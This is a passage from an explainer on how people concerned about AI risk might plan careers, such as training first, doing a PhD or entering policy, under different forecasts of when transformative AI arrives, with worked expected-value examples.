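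Ord worries that the AI safety community is betting on early arrival rather than hedging, though he admits that it is hard to know everything people are working on. If transformative AI took until 2035, different companies might lead the field, voters might care much more about AI, and specialists who had warned that it would come sooner might have lost their credibility. He therefore favours plans that depend less on the details of today's politics, and suggests spending less time on the daily AI news.

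### The case for acting as if AI will arrive soon

The main argument on the other side is that a person's work would have more leverage, meaning it would do more good, if AI arrived soon. tlevin (2026), on the blog *Multiplier*, summarises two reasons Ryan Greenblatt gives for this. Few people are working on the problem now, whereas many more will later, including world leaders. The work is also easier to aim well, because the companies, methods and politicians that matter are probably the ones already in place.

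It is also easier to recover from expecting AI too early than from expecting it too late. Someone who prepared for an early date can make new plans if AI turns out to be late, but someone who was still training when AI arrived can't get those years back. Preparing for an early date would still have a downside if AI came late, because a movement or a research field can't be built in a hurry just before AI arrives.

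Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives reasons to focus on scenarios in which transformative AI arrives later. More time would let people working on AI risk raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better. Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is a good one. Two researchers separately estimated how much more valuable a future without a takeover would be if AI research became fully automated by 2035 instead of by 2027, and their answers were 29% and 54%. A major reason for the difference between the two dates was that a sudden change in 2027 would make it easier for a handful of people to seize power.

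On these figures, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers could plausibly do this, and so should focus on the early scenario. It advises funders to aim closer to 2035, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well at short notice. It suggests that people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, tentatively plan for dates like 2045. The estimates behind this advice are fragile, and Forethought's researchers say they could easily have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

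Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it presumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. Taken literally, the first condition would rule out most training, since nobody who enrols on a long course now will finish it by the end of next year. More practically, a career plan should include some useful work in the next year and still make sense if nothing decisive happens. For example, a doctoral student could publish research on current AI systems while learning. Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence in 2027 likely to go well, which is why he thinks the world needs more time.

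### Should someone train first or start now?

Suppose a person does 1 unit of good a year if they start work now. If they train for four years first, they do none during training and 2 units a year afterwards. Suppose also that nothing they do after transformative AI arrives counts.

| When AI arrives | Chance | Good done by starting now | Good done by training first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 30% | 3 | 0 |
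| Year 8 | 40% | 8 | 8 |
| Year 20 | 30% | 20 | 32 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 10.1 | 12.8 |

Someone who planned only for the median, year 8, would think the two choices were equally good. Over the whole distribution, training has the higher expected value, 12.8 units compared with 10.1. This is because years 3 and 20 are equally likely, but training produces 12 more units than the other choice if AI arrives in year 20 and only 3 fewer if it arrives in year 3.

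Starting now could be better than training if work has more leverage in the three-year case. If each unit of work in that case counts *w* times as much as work in the other cases, starting now is worth 0.9*w* + 9.2, while training is still worth 12.8. Starting now is better only if *w* is more than 4.

The answer also depends on the other assumptions:

| Change to the example | Result |
|---|---|
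| Training raises yearly output by 50% instead of 100% | Starting now wins, 10.1 to 9.6 |
| The chances are 60%, 25% and 15% | A tie, at 6.8 each |
| Work in the 20-year case counts half as much | Starting now wins if work in the three-year case counts more than twice as much |
| In the three-year case, the trainee sees AI coming, leaves after two years and works for the third | Starting now wins only if work in that case counts more than six times as much |

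The example ignores the useful work students often do and what people learn on the job, so the real difference between the choices may be smaller. Some important decisions will probably come after AI arrives, which favours training, but four years of study might prepare someone for a field that no longer exists in the same form. The example also leaves out money, health and what other people are doing. Other people's choices matter because if everyone in a field trained first, nobody would be available in the three-year case.

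### How the advice changes with experience

In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd described three scenarios for career planning:

- **Fast.** People at the leading AI companies are right that they will have an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and AGI perhaps follows between 2028 and 2030.
- **Somewhat slower.** Bottlenecks and slower growth in computing power delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s.
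- **Plateau.** Current methods stop working well and become too expensive to scale up, and progress stalls, potentially for several decades.

In the fast scenario, a student who has just started college might not graduate before AGI arrives. Ten years later, the same person could have an influential government job and perhaps 10 to 100 times as much ability to help. Todd therefore thinks younger people should usually plan for the middle scenario, even though AGI may arrive before they are ready. Established professionals have less to gain from further preparation, so they can concentrate on the fast scenario.

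Todd describes the best time to have an impact as the point where a person's rising ability crosses the falling leverage of work on AI. More exactly, someone who will have most of their impact in one short period should keep preparing as long as their ability is growing proportionally faster than the value of a given piece of work is falling. If their ability rises tenfold over ten years, or about 26% a year, waiting is better if the expected value of the work, accounting for the risk that AI arrives first, falls by less than 21% a year. A senior official whose influence grows by 5% a year should act now if the value is falling by more than about 5% a year.

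Suppose work done after superintelligence arrives has no value. For someone who shares Paul Christiano's view that it has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, a year of preparation would have to make them 50% more effective to offset the risk of being too late. Few courses improve people that much, though a first job in the field might.

According to Todd, many people have moved into work on AI risk within months. METR told him that it had about 30 excellent projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. He advises people who want to enter the field to learn the basics, ask people at organisations they like what would make them a strong candidate in three months, complete a small project to show employers, and apply widely for jobs and fellowships. Many of the jobs are very competitive. People who get no offers could spend a year or two learning a useful skill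 elsewhere, and people who can't change jobs could donate.

Todd also warns against choosing a career mainly because AI will take a long time to automate it. A student who could become a consultant would probably earn less as a plumber for years, even if plumbers' pay is rising and consultants' pay is falling. He recommends choosing office work that depends more on social skills or management, and being ready to change direction again.

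### Is a PhD too slow?

In early 2023 Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* that a person's fit with a particular PhD matters much more than the date of AGI. Supervisors vary enormously, and only some careers require the degree.

Lawsen used a Metaculus question with a median then of July 2027, evidently the one about "weakly general" AI, to check how much timelines could matter. Forecasters gave a 41% chance that the system was more than six years away and a 9% chance that it already existed. Excluding the 9%, the chance of having more than six years was 41/91, or 45%. Lawsen concluded that a six-year delay would be worthwhile if it made a person a little more than twice as effective, even if work after AGI was worthless.

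This shortcut underestimates the loss from delay, because it accounts for whether any time is left after the PhD but not how much. In the training example, there is a 70% chance that AI arrives after the training ends, but training reduces expected working years from 10.1 to 6.4, or 63% of the original figure. Lawsen points out that his calculation also omits a benefit of PhDs, which are often more like junior research jobs than periods of study. Some students produce important papers by their second year.

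One commenter on Lawsen's post objected that the AI safety community is growing so fast that an extra year of work now could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one in ten years. Lawsen replied that experienced researchers may become more valuable as the field grows, because newcomers need direction. He added that leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one. Another commenter agreed that fit matters a lot but thought that shorter timelines should still raise the standard of fit that justifies a PhD. Lawsen and this commenter could both be right, since a change in timelines might leave the best choice the same for most people but change it for those who were undecided.

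Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, recommend a PhD mainly to people who want to become research leads, who come up with research ideas and direct others. Testing an idea can take six months, but a good supervisor can often tell in a weekly meeting whether it is promising, so students learn to judge ideas much faster than they would alone. Becoming a research lead typically takes about five years, so Gleave and colleagues think this path looks unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI within five years, but much better to someone who expects it in ten. They don't think a PhD is the best preparation for most other roles in AI safety.

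*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a German doctoral programme, objects that a PhD takes three to seven years, that academics lack the computing power and access to unreleased models that much safety research needs, and that most papers have no practical effect. The author also found the feedback slow, with perhaps one meeting a week and a supervisor who may not know the subject. Gleave seems to have had the opposite experience, but both accept that the quality of the supervisor makes a huge difference. The author still thinks a PhD can be the best option for someone who can't get a safety job, and advises students to decide in advance when they will reconsider and to leave if it isn't working.

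A five-year PhD that starts in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032. Ord's forecast implies about a 25% chance that transformative AI will arrive by late 2031, and a typical AI safety leader's forecast implies about a 40% chance of AGI by then. With those odds, an excellent supervisor or a strong personal fit could easily outweigh the risk of finishing too late. But if Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, AI could be better at research than the student's professors before the first year is over. The PhD would then be worth starting only for what the student could do during it, or as a fallback in case the forecast is wrong.

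### Careers in policy

Which policy jobs are most useful depends partly on when transformative AI arrives. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, thinks that policy work inside AI companies can matter even if AI arrives very soon, and that work on US government policy matters on almost any timeline. Work on policy in China or in middle powers matters more if AI takes longer. Forethought likewise thinks that supporting candidates for state or junior national office is more valuable on later timelines, because the candidates need time to reach more powerful positions. If AI research might be fully automated by 2027, writing detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques would be more useful.

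tlevin works through the choice between starting an entry-level policy job in January 2027 and first taking a two-year master's degree that makes a person 40% more effective each year. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the choices tie, since seven years of work equals five years at 1.4 times the output. With a spread of dates, the degree barely wins.

tlevin then replaces the date of AI's arrival with the dates of the most important decisions about it, some of which will come before AI arrives and some after. The shares below are rough figures that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation, and the multipliers are tlevin's guesses at how much more or less a person's work would count in each period.

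| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier for leverage | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 |

In the example, the degree makes no difference after 2036. Up to then, without the multipliers, going straight to work scores 60 and taking the degree scores 63, because the graduate misses the first period but gets 1.4 times the remaining 45. With the multipliers, going straight to work scores 90 and the degree still scores 63.

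tlevin took the multipliers from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be completely wrong. But the degree loses even with a much smaller advantage for early work. The two choices tie when work before 2029 counts 1.2 times as much as work in the next two periods, compared with the factor of 4 in the training example. Most of the difference comes from the benefit of the training, which raises output by only 40% here but doubles it in the other example. A student who expected a master's to open doors that would otherwise stay shut could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

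About 44% of the total weighted score falls before 2029. tlevin isn't sure that the AI safety field's current balance of work is far from this, which is a reason to doubt Ord's worry that the field is betting too heavily on early arrival. tlevin is on a four-year leave from a master's degree and probably won't go back.
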